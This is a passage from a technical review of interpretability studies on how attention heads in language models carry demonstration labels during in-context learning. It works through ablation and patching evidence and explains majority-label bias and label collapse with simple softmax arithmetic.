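They also tested how much of the demonstrations' information ends up at the label words. They kept only the demonstrations' vectors at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J still gave the same answer as with the full prompt 89% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they kept random other words in place of the label words, the answers matched 49% of the time, or 71% with the best of 20 random choices. GPT2-XL matched its full-prompt answers less often than GPT-J when the label words were kept, at 79%.

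The evidence for the later steps was weaker. In the deep layers, the attention weights from the answer position to the label words predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a correlation, and because Wang and colleagues summed the attention of all the heads in a layer, it doesn't show which heads matter.

### Six heads for each label

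Yu and Ananiadou looked for the individual heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the labels in five datasets (financial news, news topics, Amazon reviews, hate speech and SST-2) with "foo" and "bar". Each prompt had two demonstrations with one label, then two with the other, then a test input whose correct label matched the last two.

They scored the heads in the deep layers in two ways. They set each head's parameters to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. They also calculated how much the head's output, added to its layer's input, raised the log-probability of the predicted label. They kept the heads that ranked in the top ten on both measures, which left six heads supporting "foo" and six supporting "bar" in each model. They then removed each group of six and measured accuracy again:

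| Model | Correct label | Intact | Without the "foo" heads | Without the "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou's main result is that removing the six heads that support the correct label lowers accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over both models and both labels. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads and GPT-J has 448, so a small part of each model has a large effect.

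Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B usually answered "bar". Its accuracy was therefore only 24.4% when "foo" was correct, well below the 50% that guessing would give, but rose to 99.2% when "bar" was correct. The experiment shows that these heads push the answer towards particular labels, but not that they compare the test input with the demonstrations. A head that always pushed for "foo", whatever the test input, would produce the same pattern.

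Ablations can also mislead because of how they are coded, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) showed in GPT-2 small. A natural way to code the removal of a head acts after the output matrix has mixed all the heads together, so it removes a slice of the mixture. This method picked out five "important" heads, none of which were among the five that a correct ablation found. With the correct ablation, removing the five heads that mattered most for a copying task, one at a time, worsened performance on fresh prompts by an average of 0.41 nats, against 0.03 for random heads. But those five weren't reliably more important for copying than for unrelated arithmetic, so some of the damage may have been general.

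Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the parameters of individual heads, which avoids the coding mistake. Their result is also unlikely to come from general damage to the model, which wouldn't raise accuracy to 99% whenever the other label was correct. But they give no comparison with random heads, and they measured accuracy, which doesn't show how far the margins moved.

### Why attention weight is not the same as influence

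Yu and Ananiadou next asked what these heads take from each position. They used the formula for a head's output given earlier, with the output matrix moved inside the sum:

$$o = \sum_{p} \alpha_p \,(v_p W_O)$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight on position $p$, and $v_p W_O$ is what the head would add to the answer position if it attended only to $p$. They called this the value-output vector. To measure how much a position favours "foo", they multiplied the weighted vector by the unembedding matrix, applied a softmax, and compared the two labels:

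$$M_p = \log P(\text{foo} \mid \alpha_p v_p W_O) - \log P(\text{bar} \mid \alpha_p v_p W_O)$$

A positive $M_p$ favours "foo" and a negative $M_p$ favours "bar". The softmax denominator cancels, so $M_p$ is the attention weight times the value-output vector's unweighted score. A position can have little influence because the head barely attends to it or because its vector's score is close to zero.

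The averages for Llama-7B, on prompts where "foo" was correct, include an example of each:

| Heads | Label positions | Attention weight | Score without the weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" heads | foo | 0.742 | 0.613 | 0.31 |
| "foo" heads | bar | 0.047 | −0.574 | −0.04 |
| "bar" heads | foo | 0.369 | −0.075 | −0.03 |
| "bar" heads | bar | 0.195 | −0.658 | −0.12 |

(These are averages over heads and prompts, so the last column isn't exactly the product of the two before it.)

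The value and output matrices of the "foo" heads extract nearly as much label information from "bar" positions as from "foo" positions. These heads support "foo" because they attend to its positions about 16 times as much. The "bar" heads attend to "foo" positions almost twice as much as to "bar" positions, but they push the answer towards "bar" because their value and output matrices extract almost nothing from "foo" positions. Judging the "bar" heads by their attention weights alone would therefore give the wrong direction of influence.

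Label positions accounted for 99.1% of these heads' total score, so the heads take their label information from those positions, as hypothesized. To see what changes the answer from "foo" to "bar", Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels in each prompt without changing the sentences. In Llama-7B, the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" positions fell by 22%, and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" positions rose by 91%. The unweighted scores did the opposite, rising by 27% at the "foo" positions and falling by 11% at the "bar" positions. The weighted scores changed in the same direction as the attention weights, falling by 12% at the "foo" positions and rising by 47% at the "bar" positions. GPT-J behaved similarly. So within these heads, changes in attention account for the change in the answer.

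But we can't tell from this why the attention changed. In the original prompts, the "foo" positions belonged to demonstrations that matched the test input and were also the closest to it. After the swap, neither was true. The heads might compare content, or they might favour nearby labels. A model that always repeated the last label would have got all of these prompts right.

Yu and Ananiadou's evidence that the heads compare content comes mainly from a case study of GPT2-large. The prompt labelled "love" and "like" as "bar", labelled "eight" and "two" as "foo", and ended with "one". For one head, they found the vocabulary words closest to its vectors. At the label after "love", the value-output vector was close to words like "BAR" and "Barron", while the key vector was close to "kisses", "love" and "happiness". At the answer position, the query vector was close to "first", "only" and "one".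 This is consistent with the head finding demonstrations by their content and copying their labels. But the case study covers only one head on one prompt, and many of the other words close to these vectors have no obvious connection to the task.

### Separating the match from the label

To show that content matters, we need to change a demonstration's content without changing its label or its place in the prompt. Gao and Gao did this in three newer models without instruction training: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They built pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one respect, then ran one prompt while replacing its keys or values at the label positions with those from the other. Replacing the keys tests how heads find the right demonstration, and replacing the values tests how they copy its label.

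In one experiment, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer. In another, they kept all the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, so that "foo" followed a complaint, for example. The table gives the change in Qwen's margin, first for the whole change of prompt and then for patching only the keys or only the values of the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply:

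| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 nats | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one from the other class | −2.87 nats | −0.55 | +0.10 |

When the labels change, the effect runs through the values. When a sentence changes, it runs through the keys. Eight heads carry only part of either effect, but in the label experiment the values at the label positions across all of layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the total. (Patching both keys and values in every layer would reproduce the label experiment's effect exactly in any transformer, even an untrained one, so only partial patches like these are informative.)

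The sentence experiment is also direct evidence for the first step of the hypothesis. The label token is the same in both prompts, so its key can differ only because earlier layers have brought in information about the sentence. In a control, replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the heads respond to whether the sentence is praise or complaint and hardly at all to its exact wording.

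Changing one sentence had much smaller effects in the other two models (0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama), though on a different set of prompts. In Llama, the effect passed through the label positions in layers 7 to 20, with almost no effect in earlier or later layers. We would expect this timing if the middle layers write the content and later layers use it, but the evidence for matching by content is strongest for Qwen.

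About twenty attention heads in Qwen's layers 10 to 23 write the class of each sentence into its label position, and none accounts for more than 5% of the effect. This step fails if the model can't recognise the class. Classes defined by letters or digits, such as the third letter of a word, never worked, however many demonstrations the prompt had. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label positions and the test input by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so at least some of the later steps work once they have class information to match.

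Finally, they replaced the test input with one from the other class, which changed Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. Patching two heads, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced 40% of this change. These heads represent the test input's class at the answer position, but the vector there is nearly orthogonal to the one that represents class at the label positions (a cosine of 0.07). The query matrices of the later heads translate between the two. The comparison that Yu and Ananiadou describe as measuring similarity is therefore a learned match, not simply a resemblance between two vectors.

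### What the reader heads contribute

Gao and Gao use the term "readers" for upper-layer heads that attend from the answer position more to label positions whose class matches the test input than to other label positions. They found about 90 readers among Qwen's 1,152 heads. They chose twenty using one set of prompts, then removed them together on a fresh set. This reduced the margin by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02. In the same kind of test on Llama, removing readers reduced the margin by 0.56 nats, and removing random heads did not change it.

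Qwen's average margin on twelve-demonstration prompts was only about 0.7 nats, so removing twenty readers eliminates roughly all of it. Yet removing the most important reader alone lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats.

To measure how much of the answer passes through these heads, Gao and Gao compared prompts that differ in the class of one or more sentences, and patched in only the outputs of the twenty readers. This reproduced about 60% of the difference in the margin in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

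In Qwen, most of what the readers collect reaches the logits through later components. Heads in the last six layers pass on between a quarter and a third of it, and MLPs in those layers pass on about 40%. The remaining third goes straight to the logits. In Llama, the readers' output seems to reach the logits without this relay. The label therefore passes through more stages in Qwen than the simple hypothesis suggests. Later components can strengthen what attention has delivered, but some weaken it, including the heads that suppress recently seen labels.

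These results are for arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao also ran prompts with ordinary labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two words swapped. With the ordinary labels, the margin is the effect of the demonstrations plus the effect of the words' meaning. With the words swapped, it is the effect of the demonstrations minus the effect of meaning. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the effect of the demonstrations, which was 2.9 nats in Qwen, and half the difference is the effect of meaning, which was 2.5 nats.

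With ordinary labels, the same types of heads carried the influence of the demonstrations, but many more heads took part. A search in Qwen found 110 more heads that matter with ordinary labels, most of which had hardly mattered with arbitrary ones. So label transfer does happen with ordinary labels, but it isn't the only thing that determines the answer, and a study that follows only the heads found with "foo" and "bar" will miss much of the transfer.

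### A dozen heads or a large population?

Yu and Ananiadou describe a dozen decisive heads, while Gao and Gao describe about ninety, none of which matters much on its own. In both accounts, though, removing a small number of heads has a large effect. Removing twenty reader heads, which make up under 2% of Qwen's heads, eliminates the average margin, and removing six heads reverses Llama-7B's answers.

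Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Yu and Ananiadou kept only heads that ranked in the top ten twice, so they could never have found more than ten per label. Measuring accuracy can also exaggerate the importance of a small group of heads. Suppose that on every prompt six heads add 0.6 nats to the margin, sixty others add another 0.6 between them, and the rest of the model subtracts 0.7. The margin is then 0.5 nats and accuracy is 100%. Removing the six heads lowers the margin to −0.1 and accuracy to zero, even though those heads supplied only half of what attention contributed.

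A few heads can be sufficient to change an answer even when removing the most prominent ones does not change it. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave Pythia-1B eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model never answered "dog". Liu then replaced the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads with their outputs from matched prompts with correct labels, which recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". When Liu instead removed the heads that contributed most directly to "cat", the model still almost never answered "dog", and it also did worse on prompts with balanced labels.

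Gao and Gao suggest that so many heads are involved because each adds little to the answer directly. No head in Qwen added more than 0.2 nats this way, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When they flipped the classes in a prompt, half of the direct change came from 14 heads and 80% came from 46. Limited output is only part of the explanation, because amplifying a few readers didn't fully make up for losing the others. On prompts with rare words as labels, removing 17 of the 20 readers caused a drop of 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the drop only to 0.46. The removed readers evidently carried information that the other three lacked.

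I find the population account better supported for models of three to four billion parameters, because Gao and Gao measured margins, used random heads as controls and tested on fresh prompts. Label transfer may be more concentrated in Llama-7B and GPT-J, but we can't tell from a top-ten list. If dozens of heads transfer labels, correcting a dozen of them may leave much of a bias in place.

### Matching the test input or finding an informative demonstration

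In both accounts, a demonstration gets attention because it resembles the test input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that this often isn't so in tasks that map one word to another, such as naming a country's capital, giving a verb's past tense or translating an English word into French. They tested six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

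A function vector is the summed output of a particular group of attention heads at the answer position. Adding this vector to a prompt that has no demonstrations can make the model perform the task that the original demonstrations showed. For instance, a vector taken from demonstrations that pair countries with capitals should make the model answer "Paris" to a prompt that contains only "France".

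To find what each demonstration contributes, Wang and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to any demonstration except one, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then checked whether the function vector of the full prompt, $v$, was a weighted sum of these:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on a demonstration's place in the prompt but are the same for all prompts in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the predicted vectors closely matched the actual ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the predicted vector to a prompt without demonstrations gave most of the accuracy that adding the actual vector did.

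Additivity was not guaranteed, even though a head's output is always a weighted sum of values. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the other positions, so blocking one demonstration could have changed the contributions of the rest in complicated ways. Some of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. Predicting each vector from demonstrations in other prompts still often gave a cosine between 0.80 and 0.85. The contributions are close to additive, but the high cosine is weaker evidence about individual demonstrations than it appears.

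They then asked which demonstrations get the most attention. In a past-tense task, "make: made" is informative, while "let: let" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word". They wrote prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them informative, so an even split would give those three 30% of the attention on demonstrations. The informative ones got 32% when the demonstrations were stopped from attending to one another, and 61% with normal attention. Earlier demonstrations evidently help the model direct its attention to the informative ones that come later.

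Informative demonstrations get more attention partly because of their keys. They still tended to get more attention in prompts where the demonstrations couldn't attend to one another. Replacing the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with those of informative ones made attention depend mostly on position again.

One experiment tested whether this is just another form of matching by replacing the query vector at the answer position with one from a different prompt. When that prompt had the same test input but unrelated demonstrations, attention moved away from the informative demonstrations, and on most tasks the function vector worked much less well. When it had the same demonstrations but a different test input, the heads mainly attended less to the demonstrations overall, and their relative attention to the informative ones changed less. So on most of these tasks, where the heads attended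 depended more on the demonstrations than on the test input.

One exception was a task that capitalises words, where "Jupiter: Jupiter" is ambiguous and "indigo: Indigo" is not. In that task, changing the test input had the larger effect on both attention and accuracy. Tasks with no ambiguous demonstrations showed no general pattern. Finding capital cities depended more on the test input, while forming the past tense depended more on the demonstrations.

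These results count against matching as a general account of in-context learning, but they needn't contradict Gao and Gao's findings. Both papers test Llama-3.2-3B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference in results. The tasks also differ. In classification, the correct answer is already in the prompt, attached to some demonstrations and not others, and matching lets the model pick the right ones. In a capital-city prompt, all the demonstrations illustrate the same rule, and the answer usually isn't among them. If the test input is "France" and a demonstration pairs China with Beijing, copying "Beijing" would be a mistake. The model needs to extract the rule instead, and an informative demonstration is the best place to find it.

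The two papers also selected their heads differently, and I suspect this matters a lot. To find function-vector heads, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts and tested whether the average could restore the right answer in prompts with shuffled outputs. Averaging keeps the rule the prompts share and blurs whatever depends on the test input. A reader head that copies "foo" for praise and "bar" for complaints would average out to a mixture of the two, so this method would tend to miss it. The two groups may therefore have studied different heads with different functions in the same model. Measuring both sets of heads on both kinds of task would test this.

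In classification, attention heads might still give less weight to less informative demonstrations. A mixed review, for example, is a poorer guide to what "foo" means than a glowing one. Gao and Gao's same-class control suggests that the choice of sentence matters little, but its sentences were mostly clear examples of their class.

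## Why does a more frequent label gain an advantage?

If reader heads copy labels to the answer in proportion to their attention weights, a more frequent label has an advantage because it can be copied from more positions. The label positions also share one softmax, so each extra "bar" takes some attention away from "foo". Whether this changes the answer depends on how much more attention the heads give to demonstrations that match the test input.

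### The tipping point

Take one reader head at the answer position, with an attention logit $s_j$ for each position $j$. A label's share of the head's attention is the sum of the exponentials over that label's positions, divided by the sum over all the positions the head can attend to:

$$A_{\text{label}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{label}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Suppose the rarer label is the correct one, and the label positions of matching demonstrations all have an attention logit $L$ higher than those of the other demonstrations. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a softmax, so we can set the lower value to 0. Each non-matching label position then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and each matching one contributes $e^L$. Both shares have the same denominator, which cancels when we compare them:

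$$\frac{A_{\text{majority}}}{A_{\text{minority}}} = \frac{n_{\text{majority}}}{n_{\text{minority}}\, e^L}$$

So the majority label gets more attention than the correct minority label when $n_{\text{majority}} / n_{\text{minority}}$ is greater than $e^L$.

If $L$ is 1, a matching label gets 2.72 times the attention of a non-matching one. One matching demonstration against three others gives 2.72 against 3, and the wrong label narrowly wins. Two against two gives 5.44 against 2, and the correct label wins easily. If all the attention goes to label positions, the shares are:

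| Demonstrations with the correct label | Demonstrations with the other label | Attention to the correct label | Attention to the other label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

If the head adds a fixed amount to a label's logit for each unit of attention, the last column is proportional to the head's contribution to the margin. Compared with the balanced prompt, the difference falls by 0.51 when the correct label is in the minority and rises by only 0.32 when it is in the majority. Label frequency therefore doesn't add a constant to every margin, unlike the label counts in the Bayesian formula. Being in the minority also reduces the correct label's margin long before the tipping point, even if no answer changes. An attention sink would shrink these differences but, as in the earlier toy example,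 wouldn't change which label is ahead.

This illustration assumes that the head extracts equally strong information from both labels, that the model has no label prior, that all matching demonstrations match equally well, and that position makes no difference.

### How strongly do real heads prefer a match?

The tipping point is very sensitive to $L$. At $L = 0$ the head's attention does not depend on content, so the more frequent label always gets more of it. At $L = 2$ the majority label gets more attention only if it is more than 7.4 times as frequent as the correct one, which is rare in a short prompt.

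Gao and Gao report that a single reader head in Qwen3-4B typically gives the matching class attention logits that are 0.2 to 0.4 higher. Even with a difference of 0.4, three demonstrations of the wrong label receive more total attention than two of the right one. The logits also vary by about 0.5 from one label position to another, which can easily mask a single head's class difference in any given prompt.

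Some heads are much more selective. With six demonstrations per label, the most selective heads in Qwen put 60% to 80% of their attention on the matching label positions. That left at most 40% to 20% for the non-matching positions, so the matching ones received at least 1.5 to 4 times as much attention. The "foo" heads that Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B favoured "foo" positions by about 16 to 1, which corresponds to an $L$ of about 2.8, though part of that difference may be due to position.

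A model therefore has no single tipping point. Its prediction depends on the sum of its heads' contributions, and in an unbalanced prompt the weakly selective heads may favour the majority label while the highly selective ones still favour the correct label.

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) gives a theoretical result for the case of very large $L$. It analyses a transformer with a single attention layer, trained by gradient descent on data in which some features are much rarer than others. Rare features take longer to learn, but by the end of training, a test input with a rare feature puts nearly all its attention on the examples that share the feature, and the prediction error is close to zero. Label frequency would hardly matter in such a model. But its examples either share the test input's feature or don't, whereas two positive film reviews resemble each other only loosely,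 and the heads in Qwen are much less selective on average.

We also don't know how well the formula describes real heads when label counts change. Gao and Gao fitted the same expression, with a term for the sink, and found that it worked for prompts of one length but overestimated the attention to matching labels in longer prompts. All the classes had the same number of demonstrations in those experiments, so we can't tell from them how a head divides its attention when only one label becomes more frequent.

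### When the labels are not on equal terms

We can drop two of the assumptions without much trouble. Let the head add $c_{\text{min}}$ nats per unit of attention for the correct minority label and $c_{\text{maj}}$ for the majority label, and let the model have a label prior of $b$ nats in favour of the majority label. The margin is then

$$c_{\text{min}} A_{\text{minority}} - c_{\text{maj}} A_{\text{majority}} - b$$

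Without a label prior, the majority label wins when it is more than $e^L \times c_{\text{min}}/c_{\text{maj}}$ times as frequent as the minority label. If the head reads the minority label only half as strongly as the majority label, an $L$ of 1 gives a tipping ratio of 1.36 instead of 2.72, and three demonstrations against two are again enough. With a label prior, the sink also matters, because when it absorbs most of the attention, the first two terms are both small and $b$ can determine the answer.

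So two prompts with opposite imbalances need not have equal and opposite effects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports a striking case. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, after four demonstrations with "Yes" or "No" verdicts. The answers stayed the same while the demonstrations changed, and two people judged the same 200 answers per dataset for comparison. These are the shares of answers that the model and the people accepted:

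| Demonstrations | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two Yes, two No (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "Yes" verdicts made the model far too lenient. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Three "No" verdicts had no comparable effect in the other direction. The paper attributes this to the model's existing lean towards "Yes", which a majority of "No" verdicts first has to cancel. That explanation doesn't fit the middle row very well, since a fixed lean towards "Yes" should have raised acceptance in the balanced prompts.

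The evidence for the asymmetry is thin. Each imbalance had only one set of demonstrations, and the set with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single demonstration provide some support for the upward effect, since those with a "Yes" verdict scored 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA than those with a "No" verdict.

### Removing one demonstration

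Yu and Ananiadou tested the attention explanation of majority label bias. They removed the last "foo" demonstration from their prompts with two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" ones, then measured attention in their twelve heads. In both Llama-7B and GPT-J, the "foo" heads' total attention to "foo" positions fell, and the "bar" heads' total attention to "bar" positions rose.

The explanation predicts this, but so does the arithmetic of the softmax, as they point out themselves. Suppose a head gives weight $r$ to the "foo" position that disappears, $f$ to the other "foo" position and $b$ to the "bar" positions. If no other attention logit changes, and we ignore the words of the removed sentence, every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-r)$:

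$$\text{foo: } f + r \;\to\; \frac{f}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{bar: } b \;\to\; \frac{b}{1-r}$$

The "bar" total must rise, and if the head gives any attention to other positions, the "foo" total must fall, because $f + r$ is then less than 1, which makes $f/(1-r)$ less than $f + r$.

We can estimate the size of the effect from the average weights in Llama-7B. The "foo" heads gave 0.742 of their attention to the two "foo" positions. If they split it evenly, removing one of those positions would lower the total to about 0.59. In the "bar" heads, attention to the "bar" positions would rise from 0.195 to about 0.24. These changes would occur in any head with those weights, even if it had no influence on the answer.

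The softmax makes this result almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that attention causes the bias. The test could still have failed, because removing a demonstration can change the attention logits in a real model. The experiment also changed several things at once. Removing the demonstration closest to the test input made "bar" both relatively more frequent and more recent, and it shortened the prompt. The experiment also measured attention rather than the model's answers.

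Their other experiment is better evidence that frequency changes answers. They built prompts with two to four demonstrations per label in random order, all with "foo" as the correct answer, and then removed one randomly chosen demonstration. Except in GPT-J on financial news, removing a "foo" demonstration lowered accuracy and removing a "bar" demonstration raised it. The sizes of the two changes added up to an average of about 14 percentage points in Llama-7B and 5 points in GPT-J. Recency can't easily explain these changes, because the removed demonstration could come from anywhere in the prompt.

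These results, together with the evidence that reader heads carry labels to the answer, make it likely that attention contributes to majority label bias. Removing a demonstration almost always shifts the attention shares, and the reader heads pass that shift on unless a later part of the model cancels it. We don't know how much of the 14 points comes from attention. Other components also respond to label counts. For example, Gao and Gao found that the last MLPs in Qwen3-4B favour the label seen most often.

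A stronger test would give the model an unbalanced prompt and force the reader heads to divide their attention between the labels as they do in a balanced prompt. If the bias disappeared, attention would be its cause. Yu and Ananiadou also tried amplifying the rarer label's contribution, which is closer to this test than removing a demonstration is.

### When every demonstration has the same label

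The most extreme imbalance is a prompt that contains only one label, like the eight "cat" demonstrations that kept Pythia-1B from ever answering "dog". Liu ran that test on six models. Accuracy here is the share of dog descriptions for which the model found "dog" more probable than "cat":

| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
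| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

No model got more than 12% right. But four of the six were little better than a coin toss even with balanced labels, so they had little ability to lose. Qwen3-8B is the most informative case because it usually answered correctly with balanced labels.

The effect is robust within this range of models. Three of them also failed on sentiment, temperature and size, with accuracy always below 15%. Pythia-1B still scored 0% with sixteen demonstrations, and changing the punctuation between inputs and labels made no difference. Two instruction-trained models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points on plain prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the chat format it was trained on reduced the gap to 18 points. The largest model tested had about 8 billion parameters, so we can't assume that much larger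 models behave the same way.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. The tipping condition offers a simpler explanation than Liu's suggestion that the model crosses a threshold and commits to a single answer. At seven to one, the "dog" label can still get more attention than all the "cat" labels together if $L$ is above ln 7, or about 1.95. With eight "cat" labels, there is no "dog" label to attend to. If $L$ is 2, replacing the only "dog" label cuts the correct label's share of the attention to labels from 51% to zero, so we'd expect a sudden drop in accuracy from simple copying.

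The 42% may also be an average over very different prompts. When Liu put one correctly labelled demonstration just before the test input, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect at the start of the prompt. Label counts cannot explain this difference, because only the demonstration's position changed.

### Tracing the failure through the layers

The patching results support a role for attention. For each test input, Liu took the attention outputs at the answer position from a prompt with balanced labels and put them into the run with eight "cat" labels. Doing this in three of Pythia-1B's sixteen layers (7, 10 and 11) raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. Balanced prompts gave 0.443, and the patch recovered 98.4% of the gap (95% interval 84% to 112%). Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, patching recovered 18% on average. Patching MLPs had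 little effect.

This traces the difference between the two kinds of prompt to what attention brings to the answer position. It doesn't show that the patch makes the model classify well. Pythia-1B was only 56% accurate with balanced prompts, so the patch mostly returned it to having no strong preference for either label.

Liu also used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. In layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave "dog" a higher logit than "cat" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, even with eight "cat" labels. By layer 14, the figure was 0%. This suggests that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and that later layers override it.

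There are two reasons for caution. The reading also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% to 49%, so later layers lose many correct answers even without a skew. The test also covered only dog descriptions. If the middle layers favoured "dog" over "cat" for every input, they would score 100% without recognising anything. We'd need the same reading for cat descriptions to rule this out.

Even if the middle layers do contain the right answer, the model can override it without a special mechanism. Before the reader heads act, the answer position mainly represents the test input, whose meaning favours "dog". The reader heads then add evidence for "cat" from eight label positions. Once they have added enough, "cat" overtakes "dog", although nothing has removed the evidence for "dog". Because the reading compares two labels, promoting one of them is enough to reverse it, contrary to Liu's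 argument that an account in which heads only promote the demonstrated label can't explain the reversal.

### What copying explains and what it doesn't

In another experiment, Liu replaced the labels with nonsense. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave these five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the model treats the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers.

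Simple copying also predicts most of this. A head that spreads its attention over five different labels copies a little of each, so the probability should spread over them too, at roughly 8% to 13% each. The probability of "dog" may be low because the nonsense labels failed to raise it, not because they suppressed it. A model that has seen no animal names as labels is unlikely to answer with one. In a related experiment with no demonstrations, three models gave the correct animal a probability of 0.2% or less, although they preferred it to the other animals at least 80% of the time.

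A similar problem affects a test with two-word labels. The models nearly always began their answer with "very" after demonstrations labelled "very positive" or "very negative", but almost never after demonstrations labelled just "positive". Liu takes this as evidence against word copying, but the second kind of prompt has no label containing "very" for a copying head to copy.

The clearest evidence against pure copying comes from a task with four animals: dog, cat, bird and fish. All the prompts below have eight demonstrations and end with the description of a dog. The figures are the probability of "dog":

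| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four animals, balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| Cat, bird and fish only | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| Cat only | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

In the last two rows, "dog" never appears as a label, so no head can copy it from a label position. Yet Qwen3-8B gives it a probability of 41% when the labels are three other animals, and only 1% when they are all "cat". The model seems to infer from the three different animals that the task is to name the animal, and supplies a fourth name. This is task recognition, and it means that the two newer models aren't limited to the demonstrated labels. Pythia-1B shows no such effect and fits the copying account much better.

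A varied set of labels can support an answer that isn't among them, such as "dog", but a single repeated label makes that answer very unlikely. Counting label positions can't explain this difference, because the count for "dog" is zero in both cases. A fuller explanation must include what the model infers from the variety of the labels.

If the heads copy labels from the prompt, the test input can't change which label they copy when the prompt contains only one. The push towards that label should then be similar for every test input, so subtracting a constant should restore much of the lost accuracy. Liu tested this in Pythia-1B with contextual calibration, which estimates the push from an empty input such as "N/A". Accuracy rose from 0% to 60% on the animal task and from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task, but stayed at 0% on a task about negation. The 60% on the animal task looks like a full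 recovery, since Pythia-1B achieved 56% with balanced labels in the main experiment, although Liu counts the missing 40 points as a failure of calibration. The result on the negation task is harder to reconcile with a constant push.

### Does the effect need causal attention?

All the models so far generate text from left to right and have a causal mask. Diffusion language models instead start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes, and every position can attend to every other. If skewed answers came from the causal mask, diffusion models should not produce them.

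Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared three diffusion models with two ordinary language models to look for label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every test input the same label. All five models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. The study used 20 pairs of label words, from "positive/negative" to "circle/square", to label the same kinds of sentences.

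Both kinds of model collapsed with eight demonstrations and alternating labels. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Base collapsed on 14 of the 20 label pairs, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 13 of the 18 pairs for which its answers were usable. Another diffusion model, iLLaDA-8B-Base, collapsed on only 4 of 19, compared with 7 of 20 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. All five models nearly always answered "circle" when the labels were "circle" and "square", and all five performed well with "strong" and "weak". The choice of label words mattered more than the direction of attention, so a causal mask isn't necessary for this kind of failure.

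But this isn't majority label bias, because the models collapsed even though both labels were equally frequent in these prompts. The counts cancel in the formula, so the failure has to come from something the illustration left out, such as a label prior or unequal readout. The label prior seems to be the main cause. In 33 of 45 collapsed cases, the model already leaned towards the winning label before it had seen any demonstrations. One exception was iLLaDA, which leaned towards "safe" without demonstrations but always answered "unsafe" with them. When the task had four labels, the winning label matched the initial leaning only 33% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected by chance.

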